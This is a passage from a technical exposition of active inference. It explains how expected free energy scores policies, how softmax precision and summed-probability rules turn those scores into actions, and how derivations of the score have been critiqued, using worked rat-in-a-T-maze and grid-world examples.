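The simplest remedy is to abandon unpromising branches. In *Sophisticated Inference*, the agent stops following a branch when the probability of an action or observation falls below 1/16. Da Costa and colleagues describe a similar rule, in which the agent drops a policy once its score is much worse than the best so far. They cite evidence that people stop thinking through a plan as soon as they meet a large loss. Such pruning can discard a good plan that begins with a loss, like the visit to the unpleasant cue. Da Costa and colleagues also concede that pruning cannot handle very long plans. For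 these they suggest hierarchical models, in which a higher level sets slow, general plans and lower levels fill in the quick steps.

Other programs organise the search differently. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists one method that extends the tree of imagined futures branch by branch, and another that computes G recursively by dynamic programming, reusing the solutions to smaller problems. Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising branches instead of visiting them all, has had the most success on large discrete problems. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* credits an earlier program that used it with the best results at the time on RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover uses an imperfect sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting.

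*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) describes an agent that plans without a tree, controls continuous movements, and starts with no knowledge of how its surroundings respond. The agent learns a model with neural networks, tracks its uncertainty about the last layer of each network, and improves its plan by following the gradient of a function based on G. The usual G counts only the information in observations, while the paper's version also rewards the agent for learning about its transitions. Nuijten and de Vries gave the agent the reward function, so it did not have to learn what counted as success.

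The agent was tested on four classic control problems in which the reward gives no guidance until the agent has found the goal. In its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the time steps and a pole balanced on a cart upright for 89%. It kept the tip of an acrobot, a two-jointed swinging arm, above the target height for 21%. It scored higher than four reinforcement learning baselines, including one with an exploration bonus tuned separately for each problem. Without its information terms, the agent did not reach the goal in its tenth episode on the pendulum, the acrobot or the fourth problem, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, although random actions did.

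Sajid and colleagues say active inference has the advantage that the modeller doesn't have to set a weight for exploration against reward, although they add that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar part. Nuijten and de Vries say more directly that the scale of the preferences acts as this weight. In their tests, though, the scale didn't need precise tuning. On the three problems where they varied it, the agent succeeded from every random starting point at scales from a tenth of the chosen value up to the full value, whereas the best exploration bonus for the rival method changed from problem to problem.

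## From scores to an executed action

Expected free energy, G, scores each of the rat's policies, but the rat still needs a rule for turning those scores into a movement. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) lists this "decision rule" as a separate component of an agent, alongside its preferences, policies and generative model. Two agents with identical scores can behave differently if they use different rules.

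### The policy softmax

Most discrete models start by turning the scores into probabilities:

Q(π) = σ(ln E(π) − γG(π) − F(π))

This combines two formulas from earlier sections. Habit and expected free energy set the prior probability of each policy, and the free energy of the observations so far then adjusts it. The new symbol, γ, is the policy precision.

The softmax takes exponentials, so each term acts as a multiplier. A policy's weight is E(π) × exp(−γG(π)) × exp(−F(π)), and its probability is that weight divided by the total for all policies. If E(π) is zero, the agent will never choose that policy, however good its score.

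Policy precision, γ, sets how strongly differences in G affect the probabilities of policies. With equal habits and equal evidence, a policy whose G is lower than another's by d is exp(γd) times as probable. At γ = 0 the scores have no effect, and as γ grows, nearly all the probability moves to the policy with the lowest G.

Doubling γ multiplies all of G, including its information term, so it doesn't change how G ranks the policies, whereas doubling the scores in C can change which policy is best. Raising γ also weakens the influence of habit, because γ doesn't multiply ln E. Suppose habit gives "turn right" a probability of 0.8 and gives "turn left" and "go to the cue" 0.1 each, and the cue scores better than either arm by ln 2, or about 0.69. With γ = 1, the rat turns right with probability 0.73 and visits the cue with probability 0.18. With γ = 4, those probabilities become 0.32 and 0.64.

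Da Costa and colleagues interpret γ as the agent's confidence in its policies and link it to the firing of dopamine neurons, citing brain imaging studies. They also cite work by Daw and others in which a softmax with an adjustable temperature (the inverse of γ) described human decisions well. That result only weakly supports active inference, since reinforcement learning models often apply the same softmax to expected rewards.

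The term F(π) is low for policies that explain what the agent has already observed, so it matters when the agent doesn't know what it has been doing. For example, the rat that left the junction and saw a wall concluded with probability 0.9 that it was going right. If going left has the better G by 1, then with γ = 1 and equal habits the weights are 0.9 for right and 0.1 × e, or 0.27, for left. The rat gives "go right" a probability of 0.77, although it would rather be going left, because the evidence that it is already going right outweighs the difference in G.

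An agent that remembers its actions doesn't need this term. All the policies it is still considering share the same past, so they have the same F, which cancels. Van Oostrum and colleagues go further and argue that F matters only when habit links earlier actions to later ones. For example, if the rat nearly always turns left twice or right twice, working out its first turn helps it predict the second. This doesn't help if both second turns are equally likely after either first turn. Their argument assumes that the agent calculates G from the actions it actually took.

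*Active inference for action-unaware agents* tests how much worse an agent performs when it has to infer its past actions. Ten agents that knew their past actions and ten that didn't each spent 100 episodes learning a T-maze with a goal in the left arm. Apart from a few lapses, the agents that knew their actions all succeeded from episode 33 onwards. The others reached a 100% success rate at episode 36, but made a few more mistakes overall. In a maze this small, using F to infer past actions works almost as well as remembering them.

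Many models use a shorter rule. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, for instance, uses Q(π) = σ(−G), which amounts to assuming that habit favours no policy, that precision is 1 and that there is no uncertainty about past actions.

Some published versions of the full rule contain sign errors. Da Costa and colleagues print a minus sign before ln E in a footnote, which would make habitual policies less probable. Van Oostrum and colleagues reverse all three signs in an appendix, although the rule in their main text is correct. Naming can also cause confusion. Functions in pymdp, the Python library behind Heins's tutorial, return −G, so higher scores are better, but the library's documentation notes that people often call this quantity G as well.

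### Three ways to pick the act

The softmax gives each policy a probability, and the agent must then choose a single action. Van Oostrum and colleagues have the agent draw a policy at random according to these probabilities and carry out its first action. An agent could also carry out the first action of the most probable policy. Da Costa and colleagues use a third method, which they call a Bayesian model average. For each possible next action, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with it, then performs the action with the highest total.

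These rules can disagree. Suppose the rat is considering four policies of two turns each.

| Policy | Probability |
|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.35 |
| Left, then right | 0.05 |
| Right, then left | 0.30 |
| Right, then right | 0.30 |

The most probable policy begins with a left turn, but the two policies that begin with a right turn have a total probability of 0.60, against 0.40 for left. A rat that adds up the probabilities for each turn and chooses the larger total therefore turns right. A rat that draws a policy at random according to the policies' probabilities turns right 60% of the time, as it would if it drew a turn using the totals.

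Adding up probabilities favours an action that keeps several good policies open, even if none of them is the best. This makes the agent less dependent on the ranking of any one policy, but it also credits a right turn with two good continuations when the rat can follow only one. The choice depends on precision too. If habits are equal and the figures in the table come from γ = 1, raising γ to 5 gives left a total of 0.52, and the rat turns left. At very high precision, the summed rule always picks the action from the most probable policy. An agent that takes the most probable policy makes the same choice at any positive γ if habits and F are equal.

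Some models don't use a softmax. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the agent always takes the action with the lowest G, so its behaviour is deterministic unless actions tie. The scores are calculated in advance for every combination of state and belief, so the agent only has to look up its next action. The result is a "policy" in the reinforcement learning sense. The paper uses γ for a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later steps, not for policy precision.

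pymdp lets a modeller choose whether to compare whole policies or individual actions, whose probabilities are summed across policies, and whether to take the most probable option or draw one at random. For random draws, a second precision, alpha, sharpens the probabilities before the draw. By default, pymdp takes the most probable option and sets γ to 16. At that precision, a policy whose score is better than another's by ln 2 is 65,536 times as probable, so two papers that both report using the standard softmax may describe very different agents if their values of γ differ.

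Random choice is useful for modelling people and animals, who don't always do the same thing in the same situation. It also means the agent sometimes takes an action it ranks lower. There is less reason to add random errors to a robot that already values information through G.

### Acting, observing and rescoring

After the rat acts, it gets a new observation and starts again. It updates its beliefs about hidden states by lowering variational free energy, scores the policies that remain, turns the scores into probabilities and picks another action. Van Oostrum and colleagues state that the agent selects a new policy at every step and discards the rest of the old one. Engineers use much the same loop in model predictive control.

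The T-maze example shows a complete run of the loop. The agent can move to the centre, either arm or the cue, and it plans two moves ahead, which makes 16 policies. Adding up the probabilities of policies that share a first move gives 0.30 for the cue, 0.27 for each arm and 0.15 for the centre. The most probable single policy, at 0.091, is to go to the cue and stay there. It scores well because the agent counts the information from the cue twice, once for each step.

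In the example, the agent goes to the cue and learns that the reward is on the right. It then scores the options for its last move: the right arm gets 0.52, the centre and the cue 0.20 each, and the left arm 0.08. Staying at the cue no longer looks attractive because a second reading would give the agent no new information. Rescoring has corrected the double counting, at least for the second move.

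The loop also lets an agent with fixed plans respond to what it finds. A rat can start on the plan "go to the cue, then turn right", see that the cue points left, and choose again. When it first scores the plan, though, it doesn't take into account that it will be able to choose again.

However, the agent isn't committed to any particular action. With the weak preferences in van Oostrum and colleagues' example, an agent that draws its moves at random goes to the cue and then to the correct arm only about 16% of the time (0.30 × 0.52). With the same preferences and scores, an agent that always performed the action with the highest total would take this route every time.

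Da Costa and colleagues describe the two kinds of free energy as complementary. Lowering variational free energy keeps the model accurate, so the agent can predict each policy's consequences. The selection rule uses these predictions to compare policies, so the agent can choose well only if the predictions are accurate.

### A worked example in the T-maze

This illustrative calculation uses the simplified maze of Wilson and colleagues with the preference scores from earlier sections: +3 for cheese, −3 for a shock and 0 for each of the cue's two signals. The rat can go left, right or to the cue. It looks only one step ahead, has no habits and knows what it has already done, so only γG matters.

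Each arm is equally likely to bring cheese or a shock. The log probabilities of these observations under C are −0.097 and −6.097, which average −3.097. In this model the rat treats the result as random and uninformative about any hidden state, so an arm has no epistemic value and its G is 3.097. The cue reads "left" or "right", each with a log probability of −3.097 under C, but reading it also provides ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information. Its G is therefore 3.097 − 0.693 = 2.404.

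With γ = 1, the weights are exp(−3.097) = 0.045 for each arm and exp(−2.404) = 0.090 for the cue. The rat goes left or right with probability 0.25 each and to the cue with probability 0.50. With γ = 4, the probability of going to the cue rises to 0.89.

Suppose the rat goes to the cue and sees "right". It now predicts a different observation for each action.

| Next action | Predicted observation | G | Probability (γ = 1) |
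|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | Cheese | 0.097 | 0.950 |
| Stay at the cue | "Right" | 3.097 | 0.047 |
| Go left | Shock | 6.097 | 0.002 |

No action offers any more information, so the scores differ only because of preferences. The action probabilities are in the same proportions as the preference distribution (0.907, 0.045 and 0.002) because each action leads to exactly one observation and γ is 1.

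Preferences did not affect the rat's first choice, however. The average of +3 and −3 is 0, the same as the score of the cue's signals, so the arms and the cue differed only in the information they offered. If a shock scored −1 instead of −3, an arm's average score would be +1, higher than the 0.693 the rat gets from the cue. With γ = 1, the rat would then go to the cue with probability 0.27 and into each arm with probability 0.37.

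If the rat with the milder dislike of shocks always took its best option, it would choose an arm without checking the cue and find cheese half the time. Checking the cue first would bring it cheese every time, but the rat looks only one step ahead, so it can't see that the cue would help it get cheese on the next move. Wilson and colleagues chose this one-step horizon so that the rat would visit the cue only for the information itself. With that horizon, whether the rat visits the cue depends on how its preferences are scaled.

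The result also depends on how the modeller defines the hidden states. Wilson and colleagues use one hidden state for both arms. If the location of the cheese is a hidden state instead, the rat learns that location when it finds cheese on the right, and this information is also worth ln 2. All three actions then have a G of 2.404, so the first choice is a tie.

This explains why the first moves in van Oostrum and colleagues' maze were so close, at 0.30 and 0.27. Their agent does treat the reward's location as a hidden state, and the cue is slightly ahead only because it is perfectly reliable, whereas the result in an arm is right 98% of the time. The agent can't leave an arm after entering it, so it can't use what it learns there, but a one-step score counts information whether or not the agent can use it. Looking one step further ahead, with the recursive scoring of *Sophisticated Inference*,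 would favour the cue more clearly.

### Removing parts of the agent

We can see what each part of the illustrative rat does by removing one part at a time. The table gives the results for a rat that draws its actions at random. The last column is the chance that it has cheese after two moves, including the cases where it happened to enter the right arm on its first move.

| Agent | First move: each arm | First move: cue | Cheese arm, after reading the cue | Has cheese after two moves |
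|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, γ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Complete, γ = 4 | 0.06 | 0.89 | over 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Policy probabilities ignore G | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Flat preferences, γ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| No epistemic value, γ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

If the prior over policies is flat and does not depend on G, each action has a probability of one third before and after the cue, whatever the rat prefers, as with the habit-only agents described earlier.

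A rat with flat preferences gives each of the four observations a probability of 0.25. Its first move has the same probabilities as the complete rat's, so an observer couldn't tell from that move alone whether the rat wanted cheese. Once it has read the cue, it has nothing left to learn and no preferred outcome, so it picks its next action at random. It gets cheese slightly less often than the rat that ignores G, because it makes more trips to the cue and doesn't benefit from them.

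Without epistemic value, all three first moves have a G of 3.097, and the rat has no reason to prefer the cue. If it happens to go there, it uses what it learns as well as a rat that uses the full G. The moves also tie if the modeller instead divides G into risk and ambiguity and removes ambiguity. The arms and the cue all have a risk of 2.404, and the arms were worse only because their results are ambiguous. Readers can try this in pymdp, which has switches for leaving out preferences or information gain.

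Inside an arm, the complete rat does no better than the one that ignores G. Every action has a G of 6.097 if the rat has found a shock, since each leads to another shock, and 0.097 if it has found cheese. The softmax gives each action a probability of one third in both cases, because all three have the same consequences, like the disconnected buttons in the glass box.

### Control over future observations

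Wilson and colleagues measure how different the consequences of an agent's actions are. They use a quantity called empowerment:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

Here I(A; O) is the mutual information between the agent's next action and its next observation, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all possible probability distributions for the agent's next action. If each action leads to observations that no other action can produce, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

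At the start, the rat has three actions but an empowerment of only 1 bit (log₂ 2). It expects cheese or a shock with equal probability whether it goes left or right, so those two actions count as one option and going to the cue counts as the other. Inside an arm, every action leads to the same observation, so empowerment is 0. After the cue, the three actions lead to cheese, a shock and a repeat of the signal, so empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. This increase in control comes from what the rat has learned, since neither the maze nor its abilities have changed.

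Wilson and colleagues treat these values as signs of intermediate, low and high agency. They also propose that exploration generally increases empowerment, so a designer does not have to add empowerment as a separate goal. Their maze illustrates this claim but can't establish it in general, and one version of the maze is a counterexample of sorts. When the location of the cheese is a hidden state, a rat can gain as much information by entering an arm as by reading the cue, and its empowerment falls to 0.

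This measure doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. In every position, the rat with flat preferences and the rat whose choices don't depend on G have the same empowerment as the complete rat. In the illustration above, a rat with no preferences visits the cue just as often as one that prefers to see cheese, although Wilson and colleagues say that the rat will increase its empowerment by visiting the cue if it has that preference.

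The paper discusses a version of empowerment called actual empowerment, which takes into account that preferences narrow down what an agent will do. Its example, from co-author Daniel Polani, is a footballer in front of an open goal. The player could send the ball almost anywhere, but wanting to score leaves only one real option. By this measure, a rat that wants cheese and always takes its best action has an empowerment of 0 throughout, because what it will do is never in doubt.

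For a rat that draws its actions at random, one can calculate the mutual information from its own action probabilities instead of taking the maximum. In the illustration with γ = 1, this gives 1 bit at the start and only 0.30 bits after the cue, when the rat nearly always goes to the cheese. Reading the cue therefore increases the control the rat could have but makes its actions less varied. A measure of available alternatives can show whether the rat has options to choose between, but not whether its preferences determine which one it takes.

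Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different observation. The T-maze that comes with pymdp combines four positions, three reward results and two contexts into 24 possible observations. Each action leads to a different position, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first move, and reading the cue can't raise it. Wilson and colleagues therefore built a simpler maze. They suggest measuring empowerment or information gain only for the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about, which in pymdp's maze means the reward.

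### When failing policies rank highest

In a larger problem, how an agent picks its action can determine whether it succeeds. Torresan and colleagues simulated agents in a three-by-three grid with no obstacles. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It planned four moves ahead, each up, down, left or right, giving 256 possible policies. Only six reach the goal, because the agent must move down twice and right twice, in any order. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did and infer which actions they had already taken.

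Torresan and colleagues compared hard goals (a single square) with soft ones (spread according to distance), each with and without goal shaping, which sets a separate target for each step. They trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

Agents with hard goals and shaping did best, and all ten reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft goals and shaping took longer to learn and still failed occasionally after episode 17. Without shaping, both groups improved at first, then did much worse around episode 50 and recovered quickly. In most later episodes, at least 60% of them succeeded. Of these two groups, the one with soft goals did slightly better, but with ten agents in each, the difference is too small to mean much.

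The agents without shaping often succeeded even though they had ranked some failing policies above successful ones. The risk term causes this ranking. An agent that has rarely tried a policy doesn't know where it leads, so its prediction is spread over many squares. This spread-out prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square is.

As a made-up example of how large this effect can be, suppose a hard goal gives the final corner a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01.

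| Policy | Risk at each step | Total over four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Successful and familiar, no shaping | 4.61 for three squares on the way, 0.08 at the goal | 13.9 |
| Untried, prediction spread over all nine squares | 1.91 | 7.6 |
| Successful and familiar, with shaping | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Without shaping, the agent penalises the successful policy for every square it crosses on the way to the goal. The policy the agent knows nothing about scores much better, even though the agent gives that policy only a one in nine chance of being at the goal at any step. Shaping removes the problem because each square along the way is then preferred in its turn. Torresan and colleagues conclude that soft goals also reduce the problem. In their version of G, the agent values learning about transitions, which gives it another reason to favour untried policies.

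The F term works against this. Here it covers the states the agent predicts as well as those it has visited, so even before the first move it is high for policies whose course the agent can't foresee. But the penalty wasn't always large enough. A successful policy scored best on both F and G only in the agents with hard goals and shaping. With soft goals and shaping, a successful policy had a low F but a high G, and was about as probable as many others.

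The other agents succeeded because Torresan and colleagues had them pick actions by the summed rule rather than simply follow their most probable policy. Of the six successful policies, three begin by moving down and three by moving right. In the agents without shaping, these two first moves had almost equal probability, and together they outweighed the moves that led nowhere. So even when the most probable single policy was a failing one, the agent might not carry out that policy's first move. The agent then scored the policies again on the next square and usually picked a correct move there too.

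Adding up the policy probabilities for each move protects an agent from a single overrated policy, but not from many of them. In the agents without shaping, the total for wrong moves rose and fell in cycles during training. Sometimes it rose just above the total for the correct moves, and the agents took a wrong turn and failed.

Every agent in the experiment used the same selection rule, so Torresan and colleagues inferred its effect from the probabilities without comparing it with another rule. They also point out that following the most probable policy would have had an advantage. An agent that carried out an overrated policy would learn where it led, and would no longer spread its prediction for that policy over the whole grid. The policy's risk would then rise, and the agent would rank it lower. Something like this seems to have happened in some of the agents anyway, since the probabilities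 of the failing policies began to fall from about episode 160.

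## Whether action selection follows from minimising free energy

The agents in the last two sections acted on their preferences because a modeller had put expected free energy, G, into their prior over policies. Many papers on active inference make the stronger claim that any agent that minimises free energy must have this prior. If that is true, G and the selection rule follow from minimising free energy; otherwise they are additions that need some other justification.

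### The usual argument

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, trace the standard argument to papers by Friston and others. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Everything that can change in an organism, including whatever determines its policies, changes so as to minimise free energy.
2. The agent infers its own policy, so it needs prior beliefs about which policies it will follow.
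3. If those beliefs favoured policies that failed to minimise future free energy, the agent would follow such policies. It would then not be a free-energy-minimising agent, which contradicts the first premise.
4. The agent must therefore expect to follow policies that minimise future free energy.
5. The future free energy of a policy is G.

Millidge and colleagues dispute the last step, but the third step is also weaker than it looks. An agent can minimise free energy just by improving its beliefs. A rat in the shock arm does this when it correctly infers where it is, and so do the habit-only agents described earlier, whose policies ignore G. If this is all "minimise" means, the first premise doesn't rule out any policy. It rules out policies only if "minimise" also means choosing the policy that leads to the lowest free energy, and then the premise already contains most of the conclusion.

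The softmax is easier to derive. If an agent adjusts its policy probabilities to minimise

E_Q(π)[ln Q(π) + G(π)]

then the best distribution is Q(π) = σ(−G). The first term rewards the agent for spreading its probability over many policies, and the second rewards it for favouring those with low scores. This gives a policy precision, γ, of exactly 1, so a modeller who sets it to 4 or 16 is making a further choice. The same derivation would work with any other score in place of G.

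### Derivations from steady states and paths

According to Champion and colleagues, another argument, in the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, assumes that at some future time the agent's predicted distribution over states will equal its preferred one. From this, the textbook derives a version of G that consists of risk over states plus ambiguity. But this assumes that the agent will get what it prefers. If we already know that a rat will be next to cheese as often as it prefers, we can work out what its policies must have been like, but we haven't explained why it would follow them.

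Millidge and colleagues mention a related argument that, for systems with a steady state, obtains G as a special case of a "Gibbs free energy", named after the thermodynamic quantity. They reply that this argument still leaves someone to explain why an agent would minimise the Gibbs free energy.

Friston and colleagues avoid assuming a steady state by working with whole paths. They describe a system whose states change under a flow plus random fluctuations. The flow must stay the same over the period in question, and the fluctuations must be smooth, follow a bell curve and not depend on the state. The "action" of a path is its negative log probability, so the path of least action is the most probable one. The ball in the bowl of oil would take this path if nobody shook the bowl.

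In the derivation, a boundary separates the system's inside from its outside, so each path of the boundary has a most likely internal path and a probability distribution over external paths. The internal path can be read as encoding that distribution. Systems with negligible noise, which Friston and colleagues call conservative particles, always take their most likely path. For these systems, the improbability of internal and active paths equals the expected improbability of sensory paths minus the expected information gain. This has the same form as G if we treat improbable sensations as the ones the system prefers to avoid.

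The derivation's weak point is its assumption that noise is negligible. Champion and colleagues explain that in a model with discrete states, this assumption requires each state to produce a unique observation. In a maze that met this requirement, the rat could see from the junction where the cheese was, so it would have no use for the cue, and ambiguity would be zero. Friston and others nevertheless keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will seek unambiguous situations and behave like conservative particles. The derivation doesn't show that agents with unreliable senses will behave this way, though it may be sensible to design them to do so.

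### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues ask what variational free energy, F, would look like if we simply moved it into the future. For an observation that the agent has already made, F compares the agent's new belief with its model:

F = E_Q(s|o)[ln Q(s|o) − ln P(o, s)]

To score a policy, the formula must average over predicted observations and use the version of the model that contains preferences, as G does. Making only these two changes gives what Millidge and colleagues call the free energy of the future:

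FEF(π) = E_Q(o,s|π)[ln Q(s|o, π) − ln P(o, s|C)]

Expected free energy looks almost the same:

G(π) = E_Q(o,s|π)[ln Q(s|π) − ln P(o, s|C)]

The first formula contains the belief that the agent would hold after the observation, Q(s|o, π), whereas G contains the belief that it would hold before, Q(s|π). Subtracting one from the other leaves

FEF(π) − G(π) = E_Q(o,s|π)[ln Q(s|o, π) − ln Q(s|π)]

The right-hand side is the expected information gain, so G is the free energy of the future minus that gain. The drive to explore comes from defining G with the earlier belief in place of the later one, not from extending F into the future.

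The free energy of the future also splits into the two parts of F, accuracy and complexity:

FEF(π) = −E_Q[ln P(o|s, C)] + expected information gain

Under this score, information counts against a policy. Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent using the score would pursue its reward "while trying to explore as little as possible". This follows if the accuracy term stays the same, but information often changes that term. For the rat at the junction, reading the perfect cue has an accuracy term of 2.404 and an information penalty of 0.693, for a total of 3.097. Choosing an arm with a random result also scores 3.097, so the rat is indifferent between the two rather than avoiding the cue.

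The rat can become averse to information if its preferences are over hidden states. Suppose it likes the junction and the cue equally, and the two places differ only in that the cue is informative. The free energy of the future is then 0.693 higher at the cue, so the rat prefers to stay at the junction.

F is an upper bound on the surprise of an observation, and the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise. Another problem with G is that it can be lower than expected surprise, because it subtracts the information gain. Under the rat's preferences, for example, the cue has an expected surprise of 3.097 but a G of 2.404. An agent can therefore lower its G by finding more information without lowering its expected surprise.

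Champion and colleagues write that although older papers treated F and G as counterparts, researchers now recognise that they are very different.

### Comparing two models of the future

Millidge and colleagues propose a different starting point. An agent should act so that what it predicts comes as close as possible to what it prefers. They represent this with two models, an accurate one of what will happen and a biased one in which preferred observations are more probable. The score is the divergence between them, which they call the free energy of the expected future:

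FEEF(π) = D_KL[Q(o, s|π) ‖ P(o, s|C)]

Having two models also deals with a problem in the idea that agents plan by "biased inference". If an agent's only model were biased towards finding cheese, it would make bad predictions about where the cheese was. Here the agent uses the accurate model to make predictions and a temporary, biased copy to represent its preferences.

The new score includes the same information gain as G, without anyone having to add it by hand. Once the agent has made its observation, the score also becomes ordinary variational free energy, provided that it is pointless for the agent to prefer a different present. The agent could then use a single objective for perceiving and planning, which it can't do with G. Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could therefore argue that the free energy principle requires this score.

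However, the score differs from G, and the difference can change what the agent does. The score equals G minus ambiguity, which is just the risk over observations if the agent's posterior beliefs are exact. Suppose a rat has no preference between two patterns and can look at either a wall that always shows the first pattern or a screen that shows one of the two at random. Under G, the wall and the screen both score 0.693. Under the new score, the wall stays at 0.693 but the screen gets 0, the best possible score, although the rat learns nothing from either. Millidge and colleagues describe this attraction to unpredictable observations as a second exploratory term. In the T-maze where the arms give random results, this term makes the arms score the same as the cue, 2.404 each, so the rat no longer has a reason to read the cue first.

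Millidge and colleagues don't argue against using G, and they leave open which score, if any, the free energy principle requires. They also suspect that a proper account of exploration needs several connected time steps, so that the agent can gather information now to get more reward later. For example, if the rat plans how it will react to the cue, its expected surprise is 3.097 + 0.097 = 3.194 for reading the cue and then going to the cheese, but 6.194 for entering an arm and staying there. The rat therefore has a reason to read the cue even if its score includes no bonus for information itself.

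### The four formulations of G

G has more than one definition. Champion and colleagues collect four formulas for it from the literature and ask whether all four follow from a single definition.

| Formulation | What the agent minimises |
|---|---|
| Risk over states and ambiguity | Divergence of predicted from preferred states, plus ambiguity |
| Risk over observations and ambiguity | Divergence of predicted from preferred observations, plus ambiguity |
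| Information gain and pragmatic value | The negative of their sum |
| Entropy and expected energy | Minus the entropy of predicted states, minus the expected log probability of states and observations under the target |

The second and third formulations are equal, and so are the first and fourth, which are never lower than the other two. These results hold if states produce observations the same way in the agent's target as in its forecast.

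The textbook's argument from reaching preferred states supports defining G as risk over states plus ambiguity. Under that definition, however, the formulation with information gain, which modellers often cite as G's main attraction, is only a lower bound on G, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that G gets smaller. If we define G as risk over observations plus ambiguity, all four formulations are available, of which two equal G and two are upper bounds on it. But Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification for that definition.

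Choosing between risk over states and risk over observations can make a large difference to what the agent does. Champion and colleagues use a two-state model to show how preferences can conflict, in which each state produces its matching observation only 60% of the time. Suppose the agent prefers the first state with probability 0.9, which implies a preference of 0.58 for the first observation. It can reach either state with certainty, and ambiguity is the same in both. With risk over states, the scores differ by 2.20, so at γ = 1 the agent chooses the first state 90% of the time. With risk over observations, the scores differ by only 0.06 because the observations barely distinguish the two states, and the agent chooses the first state 52% of the time.

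When each state has its own unique observation, all four formulations agree. This is also the case that the path-based derivation covers.

### Why inferring a preferred future is not planning

An agent might select actions without using the expected free energy, G. It could multiply its model by its preferences, as if preferred outcomes were more likely, and infer which actions would go with those outcomes. Researchers call this approach planning as inference. One form of it, KL control, minimises only the variational free energy of a model that includes preferences.

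The trouble is that inference treats the agent's luck in the same way as its actions. Suppose a safe act always gives a reward of 2, while a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.5. The agent starts with no bias toward either act and weights each outcome by exp(reward):

- The safe act has a weight of e² = 7.39.
- Winning the gamble has a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.84.
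- Losing the gamble has a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.90.

The gamble's total is 15.74, so its probability is 15.74 / (15.74 + 7.39) = 0.68. Given that the agent gambles, it believes it will win with probability 14.84 / 15.74 = 0.94, although the true chance is 0.1.

Each step of this calculation is correct, but it infers what the agent probably did if things turned out well, just as we can infer that someone with very large lottery winnings probably bought a ticket. The agent instead needs to know what will happen if it gambles, and its preferences are not evidence about that. This problem is known as optimistic inference.

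G avoids it because the agent predicts the outcomes of each act before comparing them with its preferences. If the agent learns nothing else from the outcomes, G is 1.17 lower for the safe act, and at γ = 1 the agent gambles with probability 0.24. It gambles this often partly because its choice is random and partly because unpredictable outcomes slightly lower the risk term.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, describe another remedy, from a 2024 paper by Lázaro-Gredilla and others. It adds a "planning correction" to the free energy:

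Σ_t H[q(a_t|s_{t−1})]

The correction is the agent's uncertainty about its action in each state, added up over time. Ordinary free energy rewards an agent for keeping its beliefs spread out, including those about its own actions. The correction cancels that reward for actions, so the agent commits to the best one.

Nuijten and colleagues present the correction as a way to stop plans from relying on luck, but in the gamble the correction alone doesn't do this. If the agent can still change its beliefs about chance, the corrected objective gives the gamble ln 15.74 = 2.76 and the safe act 2, so the agent now gambles every time. It chooses the safe act only if the rewards shrink to less than about two thirds of their size.

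Nuijten and de Vries add the missing condition by fixing the agent's beliefs about transitions to its model's predictions, because planning can't change the probabilities of those transitions. The planning correction then reduces the objective to expected reward, apart from any information terms. The table shows how each change affects the gamble.

| Beliefs about chance | Planning correction | Probability of gambling | Believed chance of winning |
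|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | No | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Free to change | Yes | 1 | 0.94 |
| Held at the model | No | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Held at the model | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |

Holding beliefs about chance at the model removes the optimism, and the planning correction removes the random choice that is left.

### Adding epistemic priors

Neither of these changes gives the agent a reason to seek information for its own sake. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* adds such a reason by multiplying the model by three more factors, called epistemic priors. In that paper and its successors, a "plan" is what most active inference papers call a policy.

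- A prior over actions, proportional to exp(H[q(s|a)]), favours plans that could lead to many different states.
- A prior over states, proportional to exp(−E[H[q(o|s, θ)]]), favours states with predictable observations. Here θ stands for the unknown parameters of the world.
- A prior over pairs of observations and states, proportional to exp(D_KL[q(θ|o, s) ‖ q(θ|s)]), favours observations that would teach the agent about those parameters.

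With these priors, the variational free energy of the whole model becomes

F = E_q[G(plan)] + complexity + constant

An agent that minimises F will therefore favour plans with a low G, though moving its beliefs away from the model also increases F. The distribution over plans that minimises F is again a softmax.

Nuijten and colleagues then prove that one can remove the epistemic priors and write their effect as a sum of entropies. Let F_C be the free energy of a model that contains preferences but no epistemic priors. Their theorem states that

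F_epistemic = F_C + Σ_t (2H[q(o_t|s_t, θ)] − H[q(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_t)] − H[q(o_t|s_t)])

The first entropy measures how unpredictable an observation is when the agent knows both the state and the parameters. One of its two copies is the ambiguity that G penalises. The other combines with the last entropy to give novelty, the expected information about the parameters. Novelty enters with a minus sign, so plans that offer more of it are favoured. The middle entropy measures the uncertainty of the next state. It favours plans that could lead to many states, so the agent tries to match the preference distribution instead of simply pursuing preferred states.

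The theorem is an exact identity, but it doesn't yet describe planning. For that, Nuijten and colleagues add the planning correction, which gives the full objective:

F_C + Σ_t H[q(a_t|s_{t−1})] + Σ_t (2H[q(o_t|s_t, θ)] − H[q(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_t)] − H[q(o_t|s_t)])
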